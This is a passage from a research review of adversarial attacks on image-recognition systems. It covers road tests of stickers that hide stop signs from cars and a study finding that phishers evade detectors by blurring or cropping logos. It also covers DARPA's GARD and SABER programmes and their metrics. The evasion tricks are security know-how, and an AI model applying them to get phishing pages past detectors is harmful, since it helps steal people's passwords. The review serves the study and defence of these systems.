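Wang and colleagues suggest that the memory in the last column is a major reason for the failures. In three of the cars, a sign shown for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute, until the car had passed its location. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If the attack works with probability p at each of n independent moments, it succeeds overall with probability pⁿ, which is about 35% for p = 0.9 and n = 10.

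A car's memory of detected signs helps attacks that make it detect a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. If the chance of success at each moment is p, the chance of at least one success in n moments is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so even p = 0.1 gives 65% over ten moments. Memory makes it harder to hide a real sign. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% by older measures to 6.6% or less.

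Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because Car 1 had no such memory and still resisted all six combinations, while the only car that the attacks fooled did have it. The patterns may transfer poorly from research detectors to unfamiliar software. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* similarly found that attacks on commercial image-recognition services were less effective than research papers had reported.

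Among these cases, the two successes are the most likely to have involved non-robust features. One attack method hid the stop sign only when the team designed the pattern on the first research detector, and another only when they used the second. This suggests that the exact pattern mattered and that an arbitrary sticker would not have worked. But the patterns were conspicuous, and, as with laboratory patches, a pattern can matter without exploiting a feature that tiny perturbations could reverse.

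The tests also took place at 5 miles per hour on a sunny rooftop car park, with only three runs per combination. An attack that worked half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. Attacks may also succeed on the road against more than one car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported that altered speed-limit signs, designed to be less noticeable to people, consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving conditions.

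### What attackers do when nobody is running an experiment

Researchers carried out the attacks in all the road tests. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use much simpler methods. They searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

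They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers to check screenshots for copied logos and login forms. In July 2022, its results were uncertain for 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most commonly targeted sites. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The other 98% or so were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

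Even the 100 selected pages mostly used simple tricks. The attackers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred a logo on 23 and cropped an image on 20. Phishers have used such tricks for decades to evade software that reads text. A phishing page still has to convince its victims, so the changes presumably left the brand recognisable to people. Blurring may well erase some non-robust features, but nobody tested whether that was why it worked.

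Apruzzese and colleagues looked only at pages about which the detector was uncertain, which leaves a serious gap in the sample. An attack that made the detector confidently accept a phishing page would not have reached human review, and gradient-based attacks often produce such confident mistakes. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

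Their economic argument doesn't depend on the sample. An attacker who can succeed by blurring a logo has little reason to use anything more elaborate. In a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, four teams had perfect scores. The winners used their knowledge of web pages and made 320 queries, while the fourth-placed team made 9,982, probably with an automated method. However, the contest ranked tied teams by how few queries they made, and the winners had first planned to copy the detectors, which takes many queries.

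*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, and applies it to software that detects network intrusions. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it doesn't add an independent search.

### Whether secrecy hides the attacks

Successful attacks may go unreported, because a victim may never notice one and a company that does may prefer not to publicise it. It is very hard to tell from a successful phishing page whether its maker used gradients or guessed. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that only the attacker could settle this with certainty. When they addressed whether real attackers compute gradients in slides for a 2023 talk, they wrote, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

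The reply is stronger for military systems. An army that found a pattern to defeat an enemy's drones would have good reason to keep it secret, and the enemy might not know why its drones had missed. DARPA's *SABER*, which describes the agency's programme for attacking military AI systems in realistic tests, calls the operational security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown".

But secrecy also hides ordinary failures, such as targets missed in fog and crawling people missed by detectors that weren't trained on them. Secrecy is therefore weak evidence of which cause is more common. SABER may eventually provide better evidence, since its team is meant to test ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years, though the results may not be made public.

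### What defence programmes ask testers to measure

DARPA's earlier programme on such attacks was GARD, a four-year effort to develop and test defences. In its call for proposals, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the agency proposed two main measures of a defence:

$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P}\qquad\qquad \text{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

N is an undefended system's accuracy without an attack, and P is its accuracy under attack. M is the accuracy under attack with the new defence, and B is the accuracy under attack with an existing one, such as Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. The first measure, the defence figure of merit, is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores. The second compares the new defence's gain in accuracy with the existing defence's gain.

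Lo and Patel's video results show how much these scores depend on the attack. Adversarial training has a figure of merit of 0.53 against the tiny perturbations it was designed for, but only 0.05 against rectangles. Training on rectangles scores 0.77 against rectangles, and its improvement is about 15 times that of adversarial training. It would have met GARD's second-phase video targets on this one attack, which were 0.7 for the figure of merit and 10 for the improvement ratio. Training on rectangles has a figure of merit of only 0.11 against tiny perturbations.

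DARPA's GARD programme planned to test defences in several scenarios, including at least one in the physical world in each phase. In *GARD*, a later summary of the programme, DARPA says that common measures of robustness may not be relevant to security. The programme also produced public tools, including a set of images for studying physical patches.

But GARD excluded attacks on military systems and general robustness to noise. DARPA excluded noise because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that random noise would almost never produce. That is sensible for a security programme, but GARD's main scores therefore measure protection against deliberate attacks and provide little evidence about claim 3.

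Official test guidance covers both adversarial inputs and unfamiliar conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing, lists robustness against adversarial inputs as a measure of model performance, alongside accuracy, but doesn't specify a perturbation norm or budget. It separately requires an independent test set that developers never see, with both familiar and unfamiliar examples. For a detector like the one in Squad X, the unfamiliar examples could include people rolling, crawling or carrying large objects. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also lists adversarial testing as a method. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) likewise distinguishes adversarial AI threats from risks in the operating environment.

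The manual also requires testers to evaluate the model as part of the complete system. This matters because, as the road tests show, a car's memory for signs can change the result of an attack without changing the classifier. Other sensors can also change the result, since a printed pattern that fools a colour camera may have no effect on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the programme's attack team must consider effects on multiple sensors. The programme's test vehicles include a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras.
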